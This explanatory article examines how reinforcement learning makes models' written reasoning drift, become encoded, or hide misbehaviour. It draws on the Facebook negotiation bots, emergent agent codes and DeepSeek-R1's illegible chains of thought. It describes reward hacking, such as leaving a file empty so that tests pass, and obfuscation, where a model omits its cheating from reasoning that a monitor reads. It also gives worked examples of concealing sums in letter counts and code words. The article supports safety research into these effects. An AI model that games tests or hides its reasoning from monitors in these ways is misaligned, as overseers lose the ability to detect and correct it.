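# Language drift, encoded reasoning and obfuscation when reinforcement learning shapes a model's chain of thought

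## What reinforcement learning can do to a model's written reasoning

Many recent large language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to learn how a model reached its answer and whether it did anything it should not have. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring what it produces, can change this written reasoning. The text may drift away from ordinary language, become a code, or stay fluent while leaving out the information a reader most needs. These changes have different causes, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the training works.

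### From human text to reward

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. They adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. After this stage, the model does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model prompted with the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers then train the model on example answers, which teaches it to reply to a question and stop.

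Reinforcement learning usually comes after that. The model writes a whole response of its own instead of imitating a text, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the score depends only on the final result, such as a correct answer or a passed test, and not on how the reasoning is worded. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that earlier models were shaped almost entirely by data that people had written or judged, and that training on outcomes may no longer give a model any incentive to keep its reasoning legible.

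The chain of thought is the text a model writes to work through a problem before answering. The essay *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* compares it to scratch paper. Few people can confidently multiply 47 by 86 in their heads. On paper, they can write 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, then add the two to get 4,042, holding only one small sum in mind at a time.

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which send information upward through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. A result that the model computes in a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it out as a token and reads it back on the next pass. Korbak and colleagues conclude from this architecture that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps must go through the written text at some point, which makes the chain of thought a kind of working memory.

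A model's written reasoning is load-bearing when removing or altering it changes the model's answer. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking for this by comparing the probability the model gives its answer with and without the reasoning. On easier questions the two probabilities may hardly differ, and the model writes out steps it doesn't need because it tends to do so. Korbak and colleagues call the need for written steps the necessity to think out loud, and the tendency to write them the propensity to think out loud. The difference matters for safety because a model that can do a task without written reasoning may leave no trace of how it did it.

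Nothing so far requires the model to reason in English. A token could mean anything, as long as the model reads it the same way it wrote it. Korbak and colleagues attribute the readability of current reasoning to a "natural language prior". They argue that learning to predict human text ties words so firmly to their usual meanings that models keep using them roughly as people do. This readability makes a monitor possible, meaning a model or person that reads another model's reasoning or actions to detect misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from the available text what the model is doing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides it into legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text includes the reasoning that mattered).

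### What one update does to the words

The rule by which reward changes a model is short. Lambert's textbook builds its whole account of the subject on an expression of this shape, known as the policy gradient:

change in parameters ∝ advantage × ∇ log π(token | text so far)

Here π, the policy, is the probability the model gives to a token, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more likely. The advantage is a single number measuring how much better the response scored than a baseline, often the average score of other attempts at the same question. The update makes the token more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

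Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem. Two are right and score 1, and two are wrong and score 0. If the baseline for each attempt is the average score of the other three, a right attempt has an advantage of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and a wrong one has 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. Suppose also that one of the right attempts has the word "lantern" in the middle of its algebra, where it contributed nothing. The update rule has no term for whether a word helped, and the simpler algorithms apply the same advantage to every token in a response, so "lantern" receives +2/3, the same as the step that solved the problem. Some algorithms assign credit less crudely by training an extra network to estimate the value of each token, but they still rely on that estimate.

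A word that doesn't affect the answer will appear about as often in failed attempts as in successful ones, so over many attempts the updates that raise and lower its probability should cancel on average. But training uses finite batches, so chance leaves some net change each time, and nothing in an outcome reward would return the word to its old frequency.

The more serious problem is that training also reinforces text that merely correlates with reward. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a forum essay, describes a model that decides loan applications and is scored by a hidden rule that favours Canadians. Early in training, the model will sometimes approve a Canadian after writing several sentences about income and education without mentioning nationality. The update reinforces both the approval and those sentences. The model may later learn to apply the nationality rule without writing anything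 about it, but continue to write the sentences about income and education. The essay offers this account as a hypothesis that could be wrong in parts. Still, the account follows closely from the rule above, and it suggests that readers of such text would be sensible to ask why a passage accompanied reward during training before asking what the passage is for.

### The KL penalty and the price of an odd word

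Developers have a standard way of holding the wording in place. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and subtract from the reward a charge for moving away from its word probabilities. The objective becomes:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL penalty for a single token is β × ln(π(token) / π_ref(token)), where β is a number the developer chooses. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

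Its original purpose was to protect against faults in the reward model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes the danger as drift into poor or unnatural language that the reward model scores highly, and calls this reward hacking. The term has since broadened to cover any case of earning the reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, such as by writing code that makes the tests pass without solving the problem.

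How much the penalty restrains depends almost entirely on β. The figures here are again illustrative. Suppose the reference model gives "lantern" a probability of 0.001 at some point in the working, and training has raised it to 0.5. The ratio is 500, and ln(500) is about 6.2. With β = 0.1, each use of the word costs 0.62, nearly the whole of the 2/3 that "lantern" gained from one lucky answer. With β = 0.001 each use costs 0.0062, less than a hundredth of that gain. A model that earns one point for a correct answer could write the word 160 times at that price and still come out ahead. (When the model writes something else at that point the formula gives a little back, which brings the average charge down from 6.2β to about 2.8β per occasion. The hundredfold gap between the two settings remains.)

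A weak KL penalty leaves a model's wording free to drift for two reasons. The first is that a small difference in reward can greatly change how often the model uses a wording. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out a theorem that training with a KL penalty tilts the reference model toward high-reward responses. In the ideal case, it multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. An unusual wording therefore becomes 500 times more likely relative to an ordinary wording of the same working once its average reward is higher by β × ln(500). At β = 0.1, that requires 62 more correct answers in every hundred. At β = 0.001, it requires about six more in every thousand, which an accidental correlation could produce. The second reason is that when wording doesn't affect the score, the penalty still pulls it back toward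 the reference, but this effect is very small compared with the random changes from any one batch.

Even a strong KL penalty measures only distance from the reference model. It penalizes an unusually clear sentence as much as a garbled one if both are equally unlikely under the reference model, and it doesn't penalize oddities that the reference model already had. Lambert notes that KL penalties have become less common in reasoning training and that many adaptations of the older code switch them off entirely. This sets β to 0, so there is no penalty for "lantern". Part of the original reason for the penalty is also gone, since a program that checks an answer against the correct one doesn't rely on learned preferences that a model could exploit.

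### Three routes to text that outsiders cannot use

Language drift is a gradual departure from ordinary human language during reward training, in grammar, vocabulary or meaning. Researchers observed it in negotiation bots as early as 2017. It can happen even when the new form works no better than the old one, as long as both earn the same reward. When familiar words take on new meanings, the change is called semantic drift, which is common in human languages. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* gives the example of "silly", which descends from the Old English *gesælig*, meaning something like "blessed". That change took about a thousand years, and the essay attributes the slowness to listeners, who have to understand each generation of speakers. A chain of thought lacks this check because only the model that wrote it has to understand it.

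Drift can end in illegible reasoning, a chain of thought that a human or another model cannot follow. An illegible passage may help the model reach its answer, or it may contribute nothing.

Reinforcement learning can favour shorthand because it is useful. Longer reasoning costs money and takes time, so some developers subtract a little reward for length, and a shorthand that fits the same steps into fewer tokens then scores higher. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes a trade-off in which a length penalty would probably remove words that serve no purpose, but would also encourage the model to pack hidden meaning into the words that remain.

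Encoded reasoning is reasoning written in a form that outsiders cannot readily read, but not disguised as innocent text. For example, the plain working "Three pallets of 14 crates make 42; 5 are broken, so 37 remain" might be encoded as "Yew-fir, bay off, oak-box", in which each tree stands for a digit: 42, minus 5, 37. Any reader can see that this is odd, but cannot follow it without the key. Liu and colleagues point to rewording as a useful test, because plain working keeps its meaning when reworded, while a code depends on its exact words. If "oak" is replaced with "timber", the code no longer conveys the 3.

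Steganographic reasoning is reasoning hidden inside text that appears to be about something else. For the same sum, a model might write "This is where the weather turns, so pack a coat." The first five words have 4, 2, 5, 3 and 7 letters, which again gives 42, 5 and 37. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) also requires that the model read back the hidden 42 and 5 in order to reach 37. If it had already worked out 37 and merely hid it in the sentence, it would be passing a concealed message. The paper reports that, as of September 2026, nobody had observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. It considers three possible explanations: current training gives little direct reward for hiding, models have too little control over their own reasoning text, or the skill is hard to acquire.

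Researchers use the term "steganography" inconsistently. Schulz and colleagues note that an earlier paper by Skaf and colleagues applies "steganographic" to encoded reasoning that is not concealed. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy published on the forum LessWrong, classifies compression and language mixing as linguistic drift and suggests no longer calling them steganography.

**A penalty on what the model writes.** In the third route, someone scores the reasoning itself. Suppose a passed test earns one point and a monitor deducts one point whenever the chain of thought mentions cheating. An attempt that cheats scores 0 if it mentions the cheating and 1 if it doesn't. When it scores 1, the update makes the cheating more likely, along with every token of the reasoning that left it out. An honest solution also scores 1, so the penalty may do some good on problems the model can solve,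 but on problems it can't solve, it can earn a point only by cheating without mentioning it.

Penalising a model when a monitor finds misbehaviour in its chain of thought can lead to obfuscation, in which the misbehaviour continues but the monitor no longer detects it. The best-known case is OpenAI's 2025 experiment with such a penalty. A model that once wrote "The test only checks that the file exists, so I'll leave it empty" might now write "I'll create the file in the simplest form that meets the test." The second sentence is legible, but it omits the plan to leave the file empty, and a reader can't tell from the wording that anything is missing.

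All of this can happen without a model intending to hide anything, because the training updates select for it. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* observes that a model can deliberately keep a suspicious step out of its reasoning only if it has enough controllability. Controllability is how reliably a model can change the form or content of its chain of thought when told to.

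A model may obfuscate its reasoning by omitting its plan to misbehave, as in the example of the empty file, or by encoding it. Omission works only when the misbehaviour is simple enough to carry out without written reasoning. If the model needs to write the plan down to succeed, omitting it also loses the reward, so the model would have to encode the plan to get past the monitor.

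## Negotiation bots and other dialogue agents that drifted from English

In the best-known early case of language drift, a team at Facebook's AI research laboratory trained software agents in 2017 to negotiate with each other in English. The drift occurred in the agents' messages to each other, not in a chain of thought. The case is still relevant here because the reward depended on the deal the agents reached and not on how they worded their messages.

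### Books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had two agents negotiate how to divide a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each agent had private values for the objects, so a ball might be worth three points to one and nothing to the other, but the whole pool was always worth 10 points to each. The agents exchanged typed messages until one marked the deal as done, and then each separately entered its version of the agreed division. Both scored zero if the entries conflicted or if they gave up without a deal, which the rules allowed after ten turns.

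The team collected 5,808 negotiations between people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. A recurrent neural network, tiny by today's standards, learned to imitate these people by predicting their next word. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. The team then had the network practise against a copy of itself and rewarded it for the points it won. Facebook's announcement of the work noted that this training used policy gradients, so the reward affected the probability of every word the agent had written.

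Two copies of the imitation model scored about 5.5 points each when they played each other. After reward training, an agent scored 7.1 when it played the imitation model, which scored 4.2. The team also tried rollouts, in which the agent drafted ten candidate messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the best average result. Combining both methods raised the score to 8.3.

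The gains were smaller against people. The imitation model averaged 4.7 points to its human partners' 5.8. The agent with reward training and rollouts averaged 4.6 to its partners' 4.2, so it beat them but scored no higher than the imitation model. It averaged 8.0 points when it reached a deal, but it did so in only 57% of negotiations, compared with 77% for the imitation model, and people often chose to walk away with nothing rather than give in to it.

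### Why the English broke when both agents learned

In the published experiment, Lewis and colleagues used reward to train only one of the two agents. They kept the other fixed as the imitation model because they had found that updating both led the agents away from human language.

Suppose, for example, that one agent writes "ball ball" when it wants two balls. A frozen partner that has only imitated people has no particular response to this phrase, so the message will often fail and training will discourage it. A partner that is also learning earns points whenever it correctly guesses what the phrase was for, and after a few lucky guesses the phrase works. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained in an interview that "there was no reward to sticking to English language" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Facebook Pulls the Plug as Two AIs Invent Their Own Language*).

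As a second safeguard, the team kept training the learning agent to imitate people, with one update on the human dialogues after every four updates from reward. Strange wording tended to earn less reward with the frozen partner, and the imitation updates also discouraged strange wording that did not reduce the reward.

Together these kept the agent's messages mostly readable. Lewis and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among when it predicts a person's next word. It rose from 5.47 for the imitation model to 5.86 after reward training. They caution that the increase may reflect different bargaining decisions rather than worse English.

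The trained agents tended to repeat the same demand turn after turn, which worked better on the frozen partner than on people. The version with rollouts would also open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. The messages were grammatical, but these phrases no longer signalled acceptance. Lewis and colleagues suggest that messages with these phrases usually came near the end of the human dialogues and seldom met further haggling, so the agent's simulations predicted that the offer would be accepted.

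### What the repetitions meant

The dialogue that made the experiment famous isn't in the paper. The slides for a talk on the project, *Deal of No Deal?* [sic] by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, show a few lines from agents that had drifted. One agent writes "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops. The other answers "balls have zero to me to me to me" and repeats "to me" to the end of the line.

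The slides give no meaning for the repetitions and omit the values and the final deal, so a reader can't check a guess about what the repetitions mean. Batra, quoted in The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language*, illustrated how such a code could work by saying that if he said "the" five times, a listener might take him to want five copies of an item. He was not translating these lines. In the longer transcript in Big Think's *Facebook Catches Two Chatbots Speaking Their Own Language*, one agent writes "i" five times in one turn and three times in the next, while the other's reply barely changes. The agent may have been counting or producing noise.

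There is a more mundane explanation for at least some of the repetition. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, trained a pair of translation agents in a similar way and found that the sender tended to keep sending the same word because it had no incentive to end a message. The obvious test for the Facebook agents would have been to change the number of repetitions and see whether the deal changed, but Lewis and colleagues don't report doing this.

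### The shutdown that wasn't

Snopes, the fact-checking site, traces the press story back to a dry announcement Facebook made on 14 June 2017. Coverage grew more sensational over the summer, until reporters were claiming that Facebook had shut down two machines that were conspiring in a secret language. Facebook had already described both the drift and the remedy in the June announcement, so there was no sudden discovery in July to cause panic.

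The researchers' own account is mundane. They wanted agents that could negotiate with people, and a private language was useless for that. "Our interest was having bots who could talk to people," Lewis said at the time. A Facebook spokesperson gave a similar reason in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, saying that the invented language wasn't what the team had set out to study. (The same article says the bots earned points for efficiency. They didn't: the paper's reward was the value of the deal.)

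Batra objected in a Facebook post that changing the parameters of an experiment is not "shutting down AI". In a passage quoted by Netimperative, he wrote that by that standard, every researcher shuts down AI whenever they kill a job on a machine. Fortune (2026) confirms that the research continued, and reports that Batra saw the same reaction to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents did drift from English, and the researchers changed the training to stop them, but the popular story is wrong about the motive and the drama.

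### A code built from nothing

The Facebook agents started with English and drifted from it. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, a paper from the same month that Batra co-wrote, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) asked what language would emerge among agents that had never seen human text.

One agent saw an object, such as a green dotted square. The other had to find out two of its properties, such as colour and style, by exchanging single symbols with the first over two rounds. The symbols had no meaning at the start. There were 64 possible objects, combining four colours, four shapes and four styles. Both agents gained a point if the questioner named both properties correctly and lost ten if it didn't. The researchers had no English to compare the code against, so they tested whether it worked on objects that the agents hadn't encountered in training,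 as a human description would.

With 64 symbols each, the agents got every training case right but only 25.6% of the unseen ones. The answering agent had mostly ignored the questions and given each object its own pairs of symbols, so it had no pairs for new objects. For example, 14, 31 and 40, 1 both stood for a filled red triangle.

When Kottur and colleagues cut the vocabulary to three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, the agents still didn't develop words for single properties. They did so only after the researchers limited the answering agent to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds, which stopped it from giving a symbol one meaning in the first round and another in the second. The questioning agent then used "Y" to ask for the shape and "X" to ask for the colour, and the answers 2 and 4 meant "square" and "red". Success on unseen objects rose to 74.4%.

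All three codes earned perfect scores in training, so the reward gave the agents no reason to prefer the one that a person could learn. They developed that code only when they were short of symbols and memory. The Mary Sue's *Artificial Intelligence Invents New Language Humans Can’t Understand* quotes Batra on a related point, that humans break ideas into simpler concepts because "we have a limit to cognition", whereas a machine could let one token stand for a very complicated thought. The codes in his own experiments only named colours and shapes.

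### Measuring the drift through translation

It is hard to measure how far a negotiation bot's English has drifted, because there is no single correct next sentence. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by using a two-step translation task. One agent translated a French picture caption into English, and a second translated that English into German. The first agent's reward was the probability that the second assigned to the correct German caption, while the second trained directly on the correct German. Nothing in the training required the intermediate message to be English, but the researchers could compare it with a human English caption for every picture.

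They scored both languages with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. With reward training, the German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. "An old man wearing a black jacket" became "a old teaching black", followed a few words later by "table table table", yet the receiver still produced a German sentence about an older man in black looking at the table. One model used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human version had "child". No training text connected the two words, so this meaning must have developed through the agents' interaction.

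Most of the improvement in German did not depend on the drift. When Lee and colleagues froze the sender and trained only the receiver, the English stayed the same and the German score still rose to 22.37, achieving about three quarters of the gain.

Their first remedy added a bonus to the reward for messages that a separate language model, trained on ordinary English, found likely. This restored much of the English, but the bonus measured only fluency, not whether a message had the right meaning. In the paper's example, two agents could satisfy it perfectly while using "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. The second remedy addressed meaning by adding another bonus when an image-matching model could match the message to the picture the caption described. With both bonuses, the English score recovered to 24.75 and the German score rose to 28.08, higher than the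 drifting agents' score.

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, took up the same relay and tried a remedy without any outside judge of English. They borrowed it from research on how human languages keep their structure as each generation learns from the last. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current sender, the student, to make a teacher.
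2. Train the teacher on the task for a while with its partner, letting it drift.
3. Have the teacher translate a batch of captions, and train the student briefly to imitate them.
4. Let the receiver adjust to the new student, which becomes the starting point for the next round.

Because the third step is brief, the student should pick up the regular patterns in the teacher's output and miss many of its oddities. Lu and colleagues checked this by scoring both models' English with a separate language model, which assigned the student's a higher probability in most rounds.

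| Experiment | Training | German BLEU | English BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Before reward training | 16.30 | 27.18 |
| | Receiver only | 22.37 | 27.18 |
| | Both agents, no safeguard | 24.51 | 12.38 |
| | Both agents, fluency bonus | 27.67 | 23.60 |
| | Both agents, fluency and image bonuses | 28.08 | 24.75 |
| Lu and colleagues | Before reward training | 15.68 | 29.39 |
| | Receiver only | 22.02 | 29.39 |
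| | Both agents, no safeguard | 27.11 | 14.50 |
| | Both agents, imitation of human text mixed in | 27.35 | 29.73 |
| | Both agents, seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 |

Lu and colleagues got the 14.50 in the table without capping the length of the English messages, whereas Lee and colleagues used a cap. When Lu and colleagues added one, the English score fell only to 23.41, so much of the collapse came from messages that trailed off into repeated words and dots. Some meaning was also lost. Using only the English message, an image-matching model picked the right picture out of twenty 21.9% of the time before reward training, 9.7% after training without the cap, and 18.9% after training with it.

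Mixing in imitation of human text, which is essentially what Lewis and colleagues had done, came close to seeded iterated learning. But a heavier weight on imitation raised the English score to 30.84 and lowered the German score to 24.64, while a light one let the English deteriorate. In a follow-up by much the same team, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found that seeded iterated learning left the agents worse at predicting real human text, while the mixed method tended to collapse late in training. They proposed combining the two.

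When Lu and colleagues switched off their remedy partway through and continued with ordinary reward training, the English score immediately began to drop sharply while the German score kept improving. This happened whether they stopped the remedy after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps, so good English early in training did not prevent later drift.

### Correct sentences with a private meaning

Both relay experiments had human captions to compare with the messages. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, instead tested whether people could use the messages. Their speaker saw two cartoon scenes of children in a park and had to describe one so that a listener could pick it out. A listener who guessed would be right half the time. The researchers ran the game with the listener that had trained alongside the speaker, and then with human listeners.

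A speaker trained only on reward, with no human text, succeeded 98% of the time with its partner and 50% of the time with people. A speaker trained only to write captions succeeded 78% of the time with people when the two scenes were similar. Fine-tuning such a captioner on the reward raised its success with its partner to 82% but lowered its success with people from 78% to 62%. Adding a KL penalty against the original captioner raised its success with people to 69%.

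The paper sorts the damage into three kinds:

- **Structural drift** is loss of grammar and fluency, as in "it is camping camping". The researchers measured it by how probable a language model finds the message. The average log probability was about −9 for the plain captioner, −442 after reward training and −12 with the KL penalty, so the penalty cured most of this.
- **Semantic drift** appeared when one speaker used "tree" for the ground. A language model that also sees the picture can detect this.
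- **Pragmatic drift** is a gap between what the partner takes a message to mean and what a person would take it to mean. The message can be grammatical and true, so a score of the text alone will miss it.

To isolate pragmatic drift, the researchers had the speaker choose among captions that people had written for the picture instead of writing its own, so every message was fluent and accurate. When training on reward changed only how the speaker chose, the partner succeeded 88% of the time and people succeeded 92% of the time. When training also changed the networks both agents used to process the pictures, the partner's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

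In one game, the speaker chose the sentence "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both pictures, so the human listener could only guess, but the trained partner picked the right picture. Lazaridou and colleagues suppose that the sentence had gained an extra meaning for the two agents, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker. This comes close to a hidden message in an innocent sentence. The reward did not favour hiding, but the agents had learned together, which was enough for them to form a shared convention.

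The best defence was to freeze the captioner so that reward could not change its English. The captioner proposed 20 descriptions, and a small separate component learned which one to send. The strongest version scored 86% with human listeners. Training against a frozen listener, as Lewis and colleagues had done, also helped most of the speakers. It raised the score of the fine-tuned captioner with the KL penalty from 69% to 75%.

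### What carried over to large language models

Lee and colleagues worked with small translation networks but expected their findings to hold for generative language models in general when fine-tuned with policy gradients. Lazaridou and colleagues thought that speakers could learn from a fixed reward model, perhaps one based on human judgments. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is similar, with a reward model in place of the frozen listener and a KL penalty in place of the imitation updates. The penalty had mixed results in these early games. Lu and colleagues found that a version of it did worse than no safeguard at all in the translation relay, but they measured distance from a separate model of English captions rather than from a frozen copy of the agent.

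In outcome-based training of a chain of thought, the model reads its own reasoning, so every update changes both the writer and the reader, and no listener stays fixed. This resembles the runs in which both Facebook agents learned and their language drifted from English. None of these papers tested this analogy, but it makes the language mixing that later appeared in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning less surprising.

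The numbers probably don't transfer to large language models. The translation agents had learned English from a modest collection of translated talks, and reward could overwrite much of it. A large language model's training gives it a far stronger tendency to use words in their usual senses. The remedies also might not work for a large model without hurting its performance, as they did here. Keeping the messages in English improved the German translations because the receiver had already been trained to translate English, and that training didn't help with words used in a private sense. A model reasoning for itself under pressure to be brief might gain from shorthand.

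Comparing the trained partner with human listeners is still useful. "Mike has a hat" would have passed both a fluency check and a fact-check against the picture. Its private meaning became apparent only because people did worse than the trained partner when given the same sentence.

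## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and open reasoning models with unreadable passages

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, and let anyone download them. OpenAI kept its models' reasoning private, so the DeepSeek models' chains of thought were among the first shaped by large-scale outcome rewards that outsiders could read in full. R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through a chain of thought.

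### Training on answers alone

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek-R1* that they skipped the usual training on example answers for R1-Zero because they suspected that imitating people would keep the model from finding better methods. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text, most of it Chinese and English.

A short prompt template required DeepSeek-R1-Zero to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags. A program compared maths answers with known solutions and ran code against tests. The reward did not depend on the language, clarity or relevance of the reasoning.

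The model made 16 attempts at each question. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), computed the advantage of each attempt from the rewards of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If eight attempts are right and eight are wrong, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1, for every token they contain.

Guo and colleagues used a KL penalty but set β to 0.001, the weak setting that barely penalized the stray word "lantern" in the earlier example. They also replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps, about 25 times over the 10,400 steps of training. After each replacement, the penalty measured distance from a model that had already drifted, so the earlier drift was no longer penalized.

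During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer. The word "wait", which it used when rechecking its work, was rare early in training and became frequent after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues also report that the model's output was hard to read and occasionally mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought. They attribute the mixing to the base model's training text. This explains which languages appeared, but not why the model switched between them in the middle of a problem.

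### A reward for staying in one language

DeepSeek built R1 to keep R1-Zero's abilities and fix its prose. The team first trained the base model on thousands of "cold-start" examples written in a conversational style. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included some of R1-Zero's own reasoning, which human annotators had filtered and corrected. Reinforcement learning followed, with an extra term for language consistency:

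language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

For an English problem, a 400-word chain of thought with 60 Chinese words scores 340/400, or 0.85. The team added this number directly to the rest of the reward, so a correct answer with some Chinese in its working would still score higher than a wrong answer worked out entirely in English.

The language reward matters most when the model gets a question right every time. Suppose all 16 attempts are correct, but eight are entirely in English and eight are 2% Chinese. Their language rewards are 1 and 0.98, with a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.01. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if half the attempts had been wrong. On easy questions, GRPO can therefore penalize a few foreign words as strongly as it penalizes wrong answers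 on other questions. But the reward depends only on which language each word belongs to, so an English sentence that makes no sense still scores 1.

Guo and colleagues tested the language reward on a smaller model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen that they had trained to imitate R1. As reinforcement learning went on, the model's language consistency gradually worsened without the reward but stayed stable with it. Maths scores were comparable with the reward, and coding scores fell slightly. The researchers describe the overall effect on performance as a slight degradation and accept it because people prefer readable reasoning.

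Comparing the full-sized models doesn't settle the question, because R1 went through several extra stages of training. R1 scored higher than R1-Zero on AIME (79.8% against 77.9%) but lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%), and on a Chinese olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). The largest drop came before the language reward was introduced, when AIME accuracy was only 59.0% just after training on the cold-start examples. The DeepSeek-R1 paper attributes this low score to the small number of examples.

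### Does switching languages help?

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, took DeepSeek's result as a hint that mixing languages might be useful. They gave 500 maths problems, in English and in Chinese, to models from successive stages of training. The models often switched to English when prompted in Chinese, especially after outcome-based reinforcement learning, but almost never switched to Chinese when prompted in English.

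| Model | Last main stage of training | Chinese problems with mixed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Predicting text | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation and human feedback | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Outcome rewards | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B (later release) | Outcome rewards | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Imitation and human feedback | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Outcome rewards | 10.9% |
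| DeepSeek-R1 | Outcome and language rewards | 27.1% |

The two DeepSeek rows at the bottom contradict DeepSeek's own account, in which R1-Zero had the problem and R1 fixed it. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be because they used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most likely next token. Greedy decoding would hide any switch that comes from an occasional unlikely choice. DeepSeek avoided it in its own evaluations because it made long reasoning repetitive and the results unstable.

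Some of the language switches have an obvious purpose. In one Chinese passage, QwQ-32B-Preview used the English word "undefined" for division by zero. One Chinese equivalent can also mean "meaningless", another can suggest "not yet defined", and both take two tokens instead of one. The model also used English names for theorems and methods. At other times, it switched languages entirely when it was stuck, and often still failed to solve the problem.

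Li and colleagues tested whether the mixing helped by blocking every English word while QwQ-32B-Preview worked on the Chinese problems. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, but the same restriction raised accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese university entrance exam. They think the model is stronger in Chinese than in English on such questions, and that it habitually switches even where this hurts accuracy. They then trained a small classifier to predict whether a switch would help or harm. Using it to guide the model's choice of language raised accuracy by up to 2.92 points.

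The 5.6-point fall is limited evidence that mixing helps, because blocking English takes away what Li and colleagues call the model's preferred language for reasoning and also disrupts its usual habits, which can hurt performance on its own. The classifier result is better evidence that some switches help. Li and colleagues also analysed checkpoints from another reinforcement learning run, in which mixing increased with training and mixed responses tended to outscore single-language ones in the same group. When mixed responses score higher, an outcome reward will reinforce the switches whether or not they caused the success.

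Anyone who knows both languages can follow this mixed-language reasoning, so it is not a code. Other open models' reasoning contained passages that even bilingual readers could not understand.

### Jose's test of fourteen models

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models on GPQA Diamond questions, removing the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder. Ten were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models trained to imitate R1.

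He split each chain of thought into chunks of about 5,000 characters, usually five to ten per chain, and had GPT-4o grade each chunk for illegibility. A chunk scoring 1 reads like ordinary working, and one scoring 3 contains some condensed phrasing. Above 5, the text becomes hard to monitor. R1's reasoning about a chemistry question went through all of these levels. It began in clear English, but by the chunk that scored 5 it had written "benz Sibelius" in place of benzyne. The chunk that scored 8 contained "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". A few words later, R1 gave its answer in the correct format.

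The average score was 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1, 3.78 for QwQ and about 3.3 for the models that imitated R1. Jose found illegible passages in every reasoning model he tested except the Claude models, typically late in the reasoning, but the final answers were always legible. In the paper's abstract, he links illegibility to larger models within the same kind of training, although in his forum summary he calls it mostly uncorrelated with size.

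DeepSeek-V3 almost never produced such text, which Jose took as a sign that reinforcement learning was the cause. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek trained R1 and R1-Zero from V3-Base, whereas V3 had also been trained by imitation and human feedback, which tend to make a model's language more readable.

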